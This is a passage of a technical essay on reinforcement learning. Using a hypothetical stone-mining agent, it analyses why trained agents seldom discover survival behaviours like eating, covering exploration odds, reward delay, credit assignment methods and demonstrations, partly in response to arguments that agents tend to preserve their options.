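Thorstad's second objection is that an agent maximises its own reward function and has no reason to do what would be best under a rearranged one. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the model does not include training. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers try to choose good ones, but argue that without such information one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour keeping options open.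 This is a reasonable starting guess about an unknown reward function, but it does not estimate how likely a particular trained agent is to eat.

### The best policy and the learned policy

A learning algorithm has only the experience that its own policy produced, and the optimal policy may be one that no agent has ever tried. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

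In the stone collector's 1,000-step world, the best policy earns 980 stones, while an agent that always mines earns 200. But an agent that shifts slightly from mining towards eating does worse at first. A meal takes five actions, and an agent that performs only four of them loses four stones and starves just as soon, so the reward rises only if it completes all five.

Starvation itself also produces almost no learning signal. Once the value function has been trained on an agent that always mines, it correctly predicts about five more stones when five steps of energy remain. The agent mines them and dies, so the temporal-difference error, which drives the learning, is close to zero, even though a meal at that point would have been worth hundreds of stones.

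## Why exploration rarely produces the behaviour

Starvation gives the stone collector almost no learning signal, so completed meals are the only experience from which it can learn to eat. It lacks experience showing that its supply of stones depends on food.

The reward for eating is indirect, not sparse. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) defines a reward as sparse when an agent that picks actions uniformly at random has almost no chance of receiving any. The stone collector's reward is far from sparse by that definition, since a random agent has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of going its whole life without mining.

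### Reward density and unrewarded steps

The frequency of reward is a poor guide to how hard a task is, according to Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They represent an environment as a graph in which every state is a point and every possible move is an arrow from one state to another. Their argument rests on three definitions:

- The reward density is the share of arrows that yield more than the base reward, which is usually zero. If E is the set of all arrows and E⁺ the set of rewarded ones, the density is |E⁺|/|E|.
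- A bottleneck is a smallest possible set of arrows whose removal would cut every route from the starting states to the goal.
- A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its arrows yields more than the base reward.

One such bottleneck is a locked door that the agent must open to finish a maze but gets no reward for opening.

Molinghen and Lenaerts first used a small grid with 101 arrows, three of which led to the exit and earned a reward, giving a reward density of 3/101, or 2.97%. They then removed up to four unrewarded arrows, which raised the density to as much as 3/97, or 3.09%, without changing the set of states. A random agent explored each version for 200,000 steps, in episodes of at most 12, 13 or 14 steps, and reached the exit less often as the density rose. This shows that density can rise while a task gets harder. It does not show that frequent reward does harm, because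 the change in density was tiny and came from removing moves that could have helped the agent. In the stone world, one action in ten earns a reward, so the density is over three times as high as in this grid.

The second experiment used a cooperative game in which four agents must cross three laser beams to reach the exits. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earns 1 point, a death subtracts 1 point, and crossing a beam earns nothing. Two of the five algorithms tested, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to find useful sub-goals by themselves. MASER looks for states with a high expected return, and HAVEN trains a second, higher-level policy to choose sub-goals. After 4 million steps, neither did better than VDN, a simpler method that does not look for sub-goals.

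When Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for crossing the beams, all five algorithms completed the task. The algorithms could therefore learn the behaviour, and had failed earlier because the reward was missing. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN can identify a sub-goal only if reaching it already brings reward. If so, these methods would not help an agent that has never seen a meal lead to more stones.

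The third experiment varied how soon the reward for a crossing arrived. Agents trained with VDN on a smaller map with two beams received the extra reward immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. The reward was potential-based, so it left the best policy unchanged, and it was equally dense for every delay. Agents learned better policies the sooner the reward came, and those with no reward for crossing learned much more slowly than those rewarded immediately. Delays of up to four steps made a clear difference in episodes of at most 28 steps. If the stone collector eats with 100 steps of energy left, about 100 steps pass before it mines a stone that it would not have mined without eating.

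### Survival as a condition for more reward

An agent must eat to survive past step 200, so eating is a bottleneck only for goals that take longer than that to reach. The stone collector can mine both its first stone and its hundredth without eating.

This difference lets the agent learn to mine without first solving the problem of food, but it also makes eating harder to discover. Catacora Ocana and colleagues point out that when an agent receives no reward, most algorithms have no basis for preferring any action and keep choosing evenly. Without a reward for stones, the agent would therefore still eat occasionally by accident, but the reward teaches it to mine instead.

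Survival is also hard to learn because it usually involves several needs. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe partially ordered subtasks, where an agent must complete several different tasks in one episode, in any order, and receives a reward only after finishing them all. Their example is an agent that has to learn both to swim and to climb. The agent gets no signal when it finishes one of these tasks, and while it practises climbing, its network may lose the ability to swim, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They base this on reasoning about how the algorithms work, not on an experiment of their own.

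Eating, drinking and sleeping have much the same structure. Suppose the stone collector also dies at step 200 unless it drinks, and drinking takes five other actions in a row. Eating without drinking would no longer lengthen its life, so the reward would not favour eating until the agent also drank. An agent acting at random would eat in 2 lives in 1,000, but would both eat and drink in only about 4 in a million.

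### The odds of an accidental meal

When the stone collector chooses uniformly at random among its ten actions, a given run of five consecutive steps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a meal. A life of 200 steps contains 196 of these runs, so the agent eats in about 0.2% of its lives. It needs roughly 500 lives, or 100,000 steps, to eat once, which is a small number of steps by the field's standards.

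But the agent soon stops acting at random. Suppose training has raised the probability of mining to 91% and left 1% for each of the other nine actions. If none of the five actions needed for a meal is mining, the chance of a meal in one life is 196 × 0.01⁵, or about 2 in 100 million.

| Probability of mining | Probability of each other action | Stones per life without a meal | Lives needed for one accidental meal |
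|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20 | 510 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 100 | 9,600 |
| 91% | 1% | 182 | 51 million |
| 99% | 0.11% | 198 | 3 trillion |

When the agent goes from 10% to 91%, it collects nine times as many stones but becomes 100,000 times less likely to eat. It would now need about ten billion steps to eat once by accident. At the best speeds that Matthews and colleagues measured, that would take less than 11 hours in Craftax but more than two years in the research version of Minecraft.

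The agent is also most likely to eat early in training, when a meal is worth least. A meal at a random moment adds about 100 steps to its life on average. An agent that still acts at random collects about 10 more stones in those steps. An agent that mines 91% of the time would collect about 91, but by then it has almost stopped trying to eat.

Crafter gives a real counterpart to these odds. Hafner recorded how often an agent acting at random unlocked each achievement:

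| Achievement | Share of episodes with random actions |
|---|---|
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6% |
| Plant a sapling | 44.6% |
| Drink | 9.3% |
| Eat a cow | 0.4% |
| Eat a home-grown plant | 0.0% |

The needs differ greatly in how easily an agent meets them by chance. Sleeping takes a single action that is available almost anywhere. To eat a cow, the agent has to find it, face it and hit it. Even an agent acting at random often plants a sapling, but the crop takes hundreds of steps to ripen, and the agent has to protect it until then.

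Three algorithms trained on Crafter's reward for a million steps planted saplings in 65% to 94% of their episodes, but none ate a home-grown plant in more than 0.1%. They ate cows in 12% to 26% of episodes. Crafter rewards the first meal of either kind, so the availability of a reward doesn't explain the difference. The agents had come across cows by chance often enough for the reward to reinforce hunting.

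Chance achieves even less in Minecraft, where Baker and colleagues put the odds of felling a single log at random at about (1/2)⁶⁰.

### How learning to mine suppresses eating

A policy narrows partly because it produces its own training data. Suppose only the correct action in a one-step choice earns a reward, and the policy picks it with probability p. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) show in *Ray Interference* that the policy-gradient update is proportional to p(1−p). If a teacher supplied the correct action every time, the update would be proportional to 1−p. At p = 0.01 the taught learner's update is 100 times larger, because the reward learner tries the correct action only once in a hundred attempts and has nothing to reinforce in the others.

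Sharing one network between different situations makes this worse. The stone collector should mine when it has plenty of energy and eat when it has little, but it uses the same weights in both cases. It spends far more of its life well fed than hungry, and updates that make it mine when well fed can also make it mine when hungry.

Schaul and colleagues studied this effect in a small problem with two situations, each with a different correct action. When the learner was doing better in one situation, improving further there often made it worse in the other. Once it had mastered the first, it hardly ever tried the correct action in the second, and progress nearly stopped. About 20% of the runs that started from low performance hit an extremely flat plateau like this. The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network, or when the learner was trained on uniformly random behaviour.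 With eight situations, the learner stalled repeatedly, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

The correct action in that problem always earned an immediate reward. A hungry agent that collects stone starts in a worse position, because none of the actions involved in eating earns an immediate reward.

Narrowing can slow learning even when the algorithm makes no sampling errors. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, analysed an ideal version of the plain policy-gradient method that always knows the exact direction of improvement. They built a chain of states, with at most three actions in each, where the number of updates this method needs grows at least exponentially with the discount horizon. The time to learn each main state is at least roughly the time for the main state two places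 earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first took 1,000 updates, the third would take about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

In theory, PPO avoids this result. Li and colleagues note that it builds on natural policy gradients, a family of methods with much better guarantees. However, those guarantees assume exact gradients, while an agent in a game estimates them from the actions it takes. With sampled actions, learning quickly can itself become a problem. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines an algorithm's committal rate, which measures how quickly the probability of an action approaches 1 if the agent keeps choosing it. An algorithm cannot be sure of reaching the best policy unless it commits slowly to actions that are not the best, such as mining when the stone collector has only a few steps of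 energy left.

The usual countermeasure is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for staying random. Entropy is −Σ π(a) ln π(a), summed over the actions. It is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the agent always picks the same one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, explains that the policy may settle before it has tried the alternatives if the bonus is too small, and stays too random to use what it has learned if the bonus is too large.

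A one-step version of the stone collector shows how large the bonus has to be. If mining earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and the entropy bonus has weight c, the best policy makes mining e^(1/c) times as likely as each other action. Keeping the probability of mining at 91% requires a c of about 0.22. With c = 0.01, each other action would have a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Many implementations of PPO rescale their estimates of how good each action is, so these values of c do not apply to them exactly. Even with mining at 91%, the agent would need 51 million lives to eat once by accident.

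Some algorithms narrow their behaviour more slowly than others, even without an exploration bonus. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) tested a variant of PPO called RePPO on Craftax for a billion steps. Without an entropy bonus, RePPO kept a more random policy and earned more reward than ordinary PPO. It roughly matched versions of PPO with exploration bonuses. The comparison measured total reward, so it does not establish whether the more random policy led to more eating and drinking.

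Randomness alone may not be enough. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments with two ways of raising entropy early in the training of language models for reasoning. Both changed how random the model was, but when the intervention ended, training returned to its earlier course and reached no better final level. Language models are very different from the stone collector, but the same objection applies, because a policy can vary its actions a great deal without producing the particular sequence it needs.

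### Combination locks

Theorists study this problem with an environment called a combination lock. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), each state has one good action, which moves the agent a step along a chain, and one bad action, which ends the attempt. The only reward is at the end of the chain. An agent choosing at random reaches the end of an H-step chain with probability (1/2)^H, so it needs about 2^H attempts, or roughly a million billion for a chain of 50 steps.

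An ordinary learner gains nothing from completing most of a sequence of actions that leads to a reward only at the end. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains why, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action in each state. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent completes the whole sequence, because earlier attempts produce no reward to learn from.

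The stone collector's meal is a short lock with five steps and ten choices at each step. It is more forgiving than the theoretical lock because a wrong action does not end the episode. The agent can start again on the next step, so a random agent gets 196 attempts in a life instead of one. But the stone collector also has a rewarding alternative to distract it, which the theoretical lock does not include.

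*ReversedQ* (2026) uses a lock that does have a distracting reward. The agent's first action takes it to one of two chains. Completing the first earns 0.25 and completing the second earns 1, and in each state only one action leads onwards. Agents struggle because they come across the smaller reward and may settle for it before reaching the end of the better chain. The stone collector has an even stronger distraction, because mining takes one action and a meal takes five.

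An agent can open a lock that requires a chain of N correct actions much faster if it explores deliberately. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) considers an agent that repeats the correct actions it has already discovered and experiments only at the first unfamiliar state. It learns at least one more step of the chain in each episode, so it opens the lock within N episodes. Reaching an unfamiliar state is useful even when it brings no reward, because the agent can learn more from there. An agent that merely adds noise to its actions may reach the same state and then wander away.

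To explore deliberately, the agent needs a way to choose where to go. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2025) gives the agent a target it cannot yet reach and lets it choose easier goals on the way. It selects goals that the agent can probably achieve, that are still uncertain enough to teach it something, and that seem to lead towards the target. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of episodes before the agent can reach the target grows in proportion to the target's distance and does not depend on the size of the goal space.

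This would be a large saving in a world as big as Minecraft, but someone has to specify the target in advance. A researcher who set "has just eaten" as the target would already have told the agent that eating matters. An agent with the target "has 500 stones" might discover food on the way, but only if it estimated that states in which it had eaten were closer to 500 stones. At the start of training, nothing in its experience connects eating with collecting stones.

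### When random exploration is enough

Reinforcement learning solves many games that it would fail on if random exploration were always exponentially slow. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for what sets these games apart, using 155 environments from Atari games, the Procgen collection of generated game levels, and simple grid worlds. They mapped every reachable state in each environment, which let them calculate the best policy exactly.

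In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by assuming that it would behave randomly after each action and choosing the action with the best average outcome. PPO solved 80 of those 104 within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. Random behaviour can therefore be enough to learn from if a good first move still improves the average outcome when random moves follow it.

Some environments require a little planning before the random moves begin. Laidlaw and colleagues capture this with a simple algorithm, GORP. At each point in the episode, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. If there are A actions and T steps in an episode, it uses T²·A^k·m steps in total. They define the effective horizon as

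H = k + log_A m

for the cheapest values of k and m that work, so that the total becomes T²·A^H. The worst case for any algorithm is about T·A^T/2, and the method is efficient when H is much smaller than T.

H is about as large as T when only one sequence of actions earns any reward, as in a combination lock. It is small when every correct action earns a point. Delaying the reward does not by itself make random exploration fail. H stays just as small if the agent receives all the points at the end of the episode, because each correct action still raises the average final score.

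For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula predicts that learning the task takes about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO solved it in under 1.5 million. Across all the environments, estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

The same reasoning shows what is difficult about a meal. Suppose the stone collector has five steps of energy left. It tries some actions on purpose and then continues at random:

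| Number of deliberate actions | Stones if they are all mining | Stones if they are the start of a meal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

With up to four deliberate actions, mining looks better, because the agent is unlikely to finish the meal by accident. With five, it finishes the meal and lives for another 200 steps, during which even random actions yield about 20 stones. The effective horizon is therefore at least 5. In an episode of 1,000 steps, GORP would need at least 1,000² × 10⁵ = 10¹¹ steps, about six times the 16.8 billion frames that Baker and colleagues used to train their diamond agent. That is still a tiny fraction of the worst-case figure of more than 10¹⁰⁰².

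This estimate probably makes PPO look better than it is. GORP tries every short sequence of actions, including those the current policy would almost never produce, whereas PPO learns only from actions its policy has sampled. Once the stone collector mines 91% of the time, PPO would hardly ever sample a meal, though GORP would still test one at every step.

Real games could also be easier than the estimate implies. The effective horizon leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar states. An agent that has learned to pick up wood, for example, may need less practice to pick up berries. The original analysis also covers only environments without randomness. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended it by making the same 155 environments repeat the agent's previous action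 25% of the time. More than half of them remained approximately solvable by the simplest rule, which looks one action ahead and assumes random behaviour afterwards. A new algorithm based on short lookahead solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and another standard method, DQN, could solve, and none of those where both failed.

### Dangers the agent rarely experiences

An agent can also fail to learn a survival behaviour because it rarely encounters situations that require it. In Minecraft, an agent that dies soon after nightfall and restarts in the morning has to go through a full day before night returns. An agent that dies earlier in the night therefore gets less practice at surviving it.

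Suppose such an agent survives the day and then lasts 1,000 steps on average after dark. According to the Algoverse team, night runs from step 13,000 to step 23,000 of a 24,000-step cycle, which is about 42% of the cycle. But the agent spends only 1,000 of every 14,000 steps in the dark, about 7% of its experience.

In its exploration experiment, the team started 70% of episodes at random points in the night. Doing the same in this example would raise the share of night experience to about a quarter, because the average episode would still contain about 1,000 steps of darkness but far fewer steps of daylight before them.

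Starting episodes at night gives an agent practice at escaping monsters but little at preparing for them, because it has had no daylight in which to collect materials for a shelter. This fits the skills the team reported, which included avoiding monsters but not building. The hoarding agent trained with the ordinary cycle of day and night, so if its episodes began in the morning, it may have had little experience of the dark.

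The same idea can make long sequences easier to discover. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe a method that starts the agent next to a known goal and moves the starting point further away as the agent improves. A stone collector that began with four of the five meal actions already done would have a 1 in 10 chance of finishing with its next action. Once it had learned that step, it could start with three done, then two, so it would search for one new action at a time instead of all five together. The method works only if the designer can place the agent in any chosen state and already knows which goal to start from, which for the stone collector again means that somebody has worked out that it should eat.

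Episodes can instead start from states saved shortly before the agent died, so that it can practise the situations that kill it. *Where It Breaks* (2026) does this in the last of seven stages of training a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, to play Pac-Man. The study kept these restarts for the last stage because small changes in the starting position could make the rest of the game much easier, which made the difficulty of earlier stages hard to control.

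Restarts of this kind need no prior knowledge of what kills the agent, so they would suit a world with many dangers. For hunger, the choice of saved state would matter a great deal, because an agent restarted 10 steps before it starves will die whatever it does if the nearest cow is 50 steps away. Even when food is within reach, a restart does not make the agent any more likely to take the five actions needed to eat. A stone collector that mines 91% of the time still has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of eating in its last five steps.

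## Why a meal is hard to connect with the reward it makes possible

Suppose the stone collector, which by now mines at almost every step, happens to finish a meal when the energy it already had would have lasted another 100 steps. The meal brings in no extra stones until those 100 steps have passed. Molinghen and Lenaerts found that delays of up to four steps were enough to slow learning.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes delays like this with a response function, which gives how much an action changes the expected reward at each later step. For eating a whole meal instead of mining, this function is −1 during the five steps of eating, 0 for the next 100 steps and +1 for the 100 steps after that. At γ = 0.99, the discounted loss is 4.9 stones and the discounted gain is 22.1, so the meal is worth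 about 17 stones, which the algorithm has to work out from experience.

### How later reward travels back

Temporal-difference learning passes information about reward back one state at a time, which is slow over long delays. If the step size is 0.1, each update moves a state's estimated value a tenth of the way toward its target. On a fixed chain of states, a state 100 steps before the reward needs about 1,000 lives to reach half its correct value. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay.

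Monte Carlo estimation instead waits until the agent's life ends and adds up the rewards it received. This avoids passing value estimates back one step at a time, but the total also depends on whatever else happened by chance after the meal.

Generalized advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses to score actions, is a compromise between the two. It starts from the temporal-difference error, δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

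A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first error counts, so the estimate depends heavily on the value function. At λ = 1 the sum equals the discounted rewards received, minus V(s_t). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error 100 steps later has a weight of 0.9405¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

How much this matters depends on the value function. Suppose it does not depend on energy and predicts 57 stones in every state, the average over a life spent mining, so its prediction does not change when the agent eats. The benefit appears about 100 steps later, when a life without the meal would have ended with an error of −56. After weighting, avoiding that error adds about 0.1 stones to the estimate for the meal, while the lost mining subtracts 4.4.

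A value function that correctly accounts for energy predicts about 64 stones just before the last bite and 87 just after. The bite therefore produces a positive error of about 22 before the agent collects the extra stones.

The table shows the estimated gain from starting the meal instead of mining, assuming the agent finishes it. The true gain is 17.2.

| λ | Weight of an error 100 steps later | Estimate if the value function ignores energy | Estimate if it reads energy correctly |
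|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001% | −4.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | −4.3 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 13% | 3.5 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 37% | 17.2 | 17.2 |

At λ = 0.95, an algorithm with the first value function would learn to avoid eating. More data would not help, because the estimate averages −4.3 however many meals are sampled. Schulman and colleagues consider such systematic error worse than noise for this reason. Setting λ to 1 removes the error whatever the value function predicts, but makes the estimate as noisy as a Monte Carlo estimate.

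### Learning what energy means

The stone collector could learn how energy relates to future reward without ever eating, since every life that ends in starvation passes through every energy level from 200 to 0. But in those lives, energy always falls as the agent gets older and collects more stones. An agent that mines at every step has 150 units of energy left when it carries 50 stones, and 50 left when it carries 150. A network can therefore predict the remaining reward equally well from energy, stones or time since birth.

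After a meal, the agent has full energy but already carries 95 stones, a combination it has never encountered. If the network has been relying on energy, its reward prediction jumps and the meal gets credit immediately, but if it has been relying on the number of stones, the prediction doesn't change.

The network can learn which variable matters only from lives in which energy varies independently of the others. Meals at many different times would provide this variation, but so would starting each life with a random amount of energy, which requires no meals. The first accidental meal could then receive credit immediately. This prediction follows from how the estimator works and would be easy to test.

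If the agent can't observe its energy, even varied experience is not enough to connect a meal with later reward. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes a small task in which the first choice decides whether the final reward is +1 or −1, but all the states in between look the same. A learner that relied on value estimates for those states failed, because each estimate averaged over both outcomes. A learner that used complete returns succeeded, but it did worse with random rewards added along the way.

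### Telling a meal's effect from luck

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines credit assignment as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Chance makes this harder, because an agent can do well for reasons unrelated to the meal it ate.

Suppose that stones come in veins of very different sizes, so that the total per life has a standard deviation of 40, and that a meal adds 10 stones on average, as it does for an agent acting at random. A researcher comparing lives with and without a meal, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, would need this many lives in each group:

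n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 40² / 10² ≈ 250

Learning algorithms also have to average away the noise, even though they don't run significance tests. Lives without a meal are plentiful, which helps a little. With an unlimited supply of them, about 126 lives with a meal would be enough. A random agent eats in one life out of 510, so it would need about 64,000 lives, or 13 million steps, to get that many.

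An agent that mines 91% of the time gains about 91 stones from each meal, so the effect of one or two meals would be easy to detect, but such an agent hardly ever eats.

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, studied the effect of reward that arrives between a choice and its consequence. They derive an approximate signal-to-noise ratio for the policy update Δθ that should teach the early choice:

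SNR ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / (Var[reward in between] × C + remaining variance)

C does not depend on the rewards. When the reward in between varies a lot, the ratio is inversely proportional to that reward's variance. Averaging over more lives raises the ratio only in proportion to the number of lives.

In their main test, an agent looked for a coloured square in a small maze, then spent 30 seconds collecting apples. It could then earn a reward by choosing the matching colour from four squares. Agents with a discount factor (γ) close enough to 1 solved the task when the apples were worth nothing. When each apple was worth a point and the number of apples varied, an agent with γ = 0.998 still began to learn, but more slowly. Performance collapsed when the researchers raised the variance of the apple reward while keeping its average fixed.

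The stones mined between a meal and its benefit act like those apples. Because the stone collector is rewarded often, the meal is harder to credit with the reward it makes possible.

### Competition from mining

Mining also competes directly with eating. The estimate for the meal includes almost the full loss of the five stones, but it captures the meal's benefit only through the value function, which may not yet reflect it. Until it does, each accidental meal can make the agent less likely to eat again.

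Training on mining can also suppress eating in lives without any meals, through the ray interference that Schaul and colleagues analysed. In their smallest problem, with two situations and two actions in each, the effect has an exact formula. Let J₁ be the probability of the correct action in the first situation and J₂ the same for the second. Under ideal training, J₂ changes at the rate

2J₂²(1−J₂)² − J₁(1−J₁)J₂(1−J₂)

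The first term is the learner's gain from its own successes in the second situation, and the second term is the damage from learning in the first situation.

Suppose the agent should mine in the first situation, when it is well fed, and eat in the second, when it is hungry. If it mines correctly half the time, training lowers its probability of eating when hungry whenever that probability is below about 15%. If it mines correctly 90% of the time, the threshold is about 5%. This interference fades once the agent mines almost perfectly, but by then it may hardly ever eat. Even with no interference left, the probability of eating rises about 640 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%.

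These figures probably understate how hard it is to learn to eat, because a real meal earns no immediate reward. However, the mathematics covers only very small problems. Schaul and colleagues argue that it extends to some deep reinforcement learning, but note that many complex tasks show no such plateaus. They suggest checking for interference by training a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data.

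They also show that mixing in 10% random actions stops learning from vanishing when an action's probability is very low. This works for a single action, but an agent that collects stone and acts at random 10% of the time still mines on 91% of its steps and almost never completes a meal that takes five steps.

### Moving the reward to its cause

An algorithm can try to shorten the delay by moving the reward earlier. RUDDER trains a network with a memory to predict an episode's total reward from everything that has happened so far. It gives each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction. The new rewards add up to the original total, so the best policy stays the same, but an action that raises the predicted total earns its reward immediately.

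For the stone collector, a well-trained network would predict 200 stones for a life of mining. The prediction would fall to 196 during the first four steps of the meal, then rise to 295 on the fifth. The meal would therefore raise the prediction by 95 stones as soon as it ended, and the agent would no longer need to trace later rewards back to it across 100 steps.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested this on a task with a similar choice. An agent could run away from a bomb at once and collect small rewards, or first walk towards it, with a small penalty at each step, for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end of the episode. RUDDER learned faster than temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods at every delay tested, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

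The gains on 52 Atari games were more modest. RUDDER's final score was higher than a PPO baseline's in 29 games and lower in 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the reward arrives well after the throw. According to the paper, the network struggles with very long sequences and can attach rewards to irrelevant events.

Dividing an episode's total reward among its steps is also ambiguous because, as *SpikeCredit* (2026) points out, many step-by-step explanations fit the same outcome. A simple method called IRCR, which *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes, gives every step an equal share. In a long life with one meal, each swing of the pickaxe would then get as much credit as eating, and only a comparison across many lives could single out the meal.

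Hindsight credit assignment measures how much more likely an earlier action becomes once the outcome is known. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a network to estimate h(a|x,y), the probability that the agent took action a in state x, given that it later reached state y. Dividing this by the ordinary probability π(a|x) gives the weight for reward earned at y. A ratio of 1 means that the action did not change the chance of reaching y, so the reward there adds nothing to the action's advantage.

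Suppose a whole meal is one choice that a random agent makes in 1 life out of 510, and the later state records only that the agent is alive at a given step. Being alive at step 150 gives no information about whether the agent ate, so the ratio is 1 and stones from that step drop out. The agent cannot be alive at step 250 without having eaten, so h is 1 and the ratio is 510. The method therefore separates the relevant stones from the irrelevant ones without using distance in time.

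In the task with identical-looking states, this version of the method best handled random rewards in between. A second version, which looks back from the total return instead of a later state, did no better than the standard method on that task. All the tests were tiny, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question.

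An agent could also learn a model of the world and use it to predict what follows from a meal. The model could combine the fact that eating raises energy with the fact that agents with no energy die, even if it learned them from different lives. Its training data would not need to include an agent that ate and then outlived the others. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that an accurate model gives values without sampling noise, but is hard to learn when observations are complex. If the agent predicts fewer than 100 steps ahead, it still depends on its value function to estimate this meal's benefit.

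### Newer work on long delays

Another long-standing approach is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that the algorithm uses to assign credit when a reward arrives. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that how fast these traces fade limits how far back they can assign credit. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) proposes traces that pick out a more precise window of time, mainly as a model of learning in the brain. A fixed window would suit eating poorly, because a meal makes no difference until the energy the agent had left when it ate would have run out, and that delay varies from meal to meal.

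In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read a record of what the agent did and identify the earlier events that best explain each outcome. The algorithm moves the reward to those events and can repeat the process to give a share to the events that made them possible. In one Crafter example, a second round gave credit to placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe, which had received none in the first.

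In the main Crafter test, the reward for technology achievements came only at the end of the episode. PPO scored close to random play. The new method beat LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model, at all four episode lengths. Their scores were close at 150 steps, but at 1,000 steps the new method scored about twice as high. This is strong evidence that better credit assignment can help an agent learn from rewards delayed by hundreds of steps in a survival game, although the rewards tested were for tools and materials, not for staying fed.

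The language model also supplies knowledge that the agent did not learn from experience. When Corcoll and colleagues applied the method to video recommendations described mainly by anonymous codes, it did worse than the ordinary step-by-step reward. They attribute this to the lack of meaningful descriptions. The model's training text probably covered what a pickaxe is for, so the Crafter results don't show that an agent could discover links between actions and later rewards by itself.

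### Credit needs a meal to attach to

All these methods depend on behaviour that has already occurred. The central theorem of hindsight credit assignment applies only to actions with a probability above zero, and in practice the network needs examples of an action to learn its effects. The language model is allowed to credit only events in the agent's own record. A learned model of the world can't reliably predict what a meal does if its training data contains no meals.

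With perfect credit assignment, the agent that mines 91% of the time would need only one meal to learn from, but it would still need 51 million lives to get that meal. If the update then doubled the probability of each of the five actions, the next meal would be 32 times as likely and would take about 1.6 million lives.

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020), from the team behind RUDDER, explains that the original method needs high-reward episodes to learn from, and exploration takes far too long to find them in complex tasks. The new version takes those episodes from demonstrations and lines them up to find the events they share. In a simple task with a key and a chest, with two to ten training episodes, it detected the important events 96% of the time, compared with 46% for the original network. It also mined a diamond in Minecraft, though not often.

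## What demonstrations supply, and what they do not

A recording of someone who eats would give the stone collector examples of meals, which it almost never produces itself. Behavioural cloning can copy those meals without estimating their value, and even poor copying would help a lot. Suppose that, when energy is low, the copied policy gives each of the five correct actions a probability of only one half. It then finishes a meal in 1 attempt out of 32, while the agent that mines 91% of the time needs 51 million lives to eat once. Reinforcement learning can then take over, because the agent's experience now includes meals whose value it can estimate.

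Recorded meals also help with credit assignment. Players who eat at different times carry different numbers of stones at the same energy level, so a value function trained on these recordings can learn that energy matters rather than the number of stones.

Demonstrations bring the learner into states it would rarely reach on its own, such as being alive at step 250, and make the right actions there likely enough for training to reinforce them. A guide could provide the first benefit without the second, for example by leading the learner to food but leaving it to work out how to eat.

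### Starting from useful states

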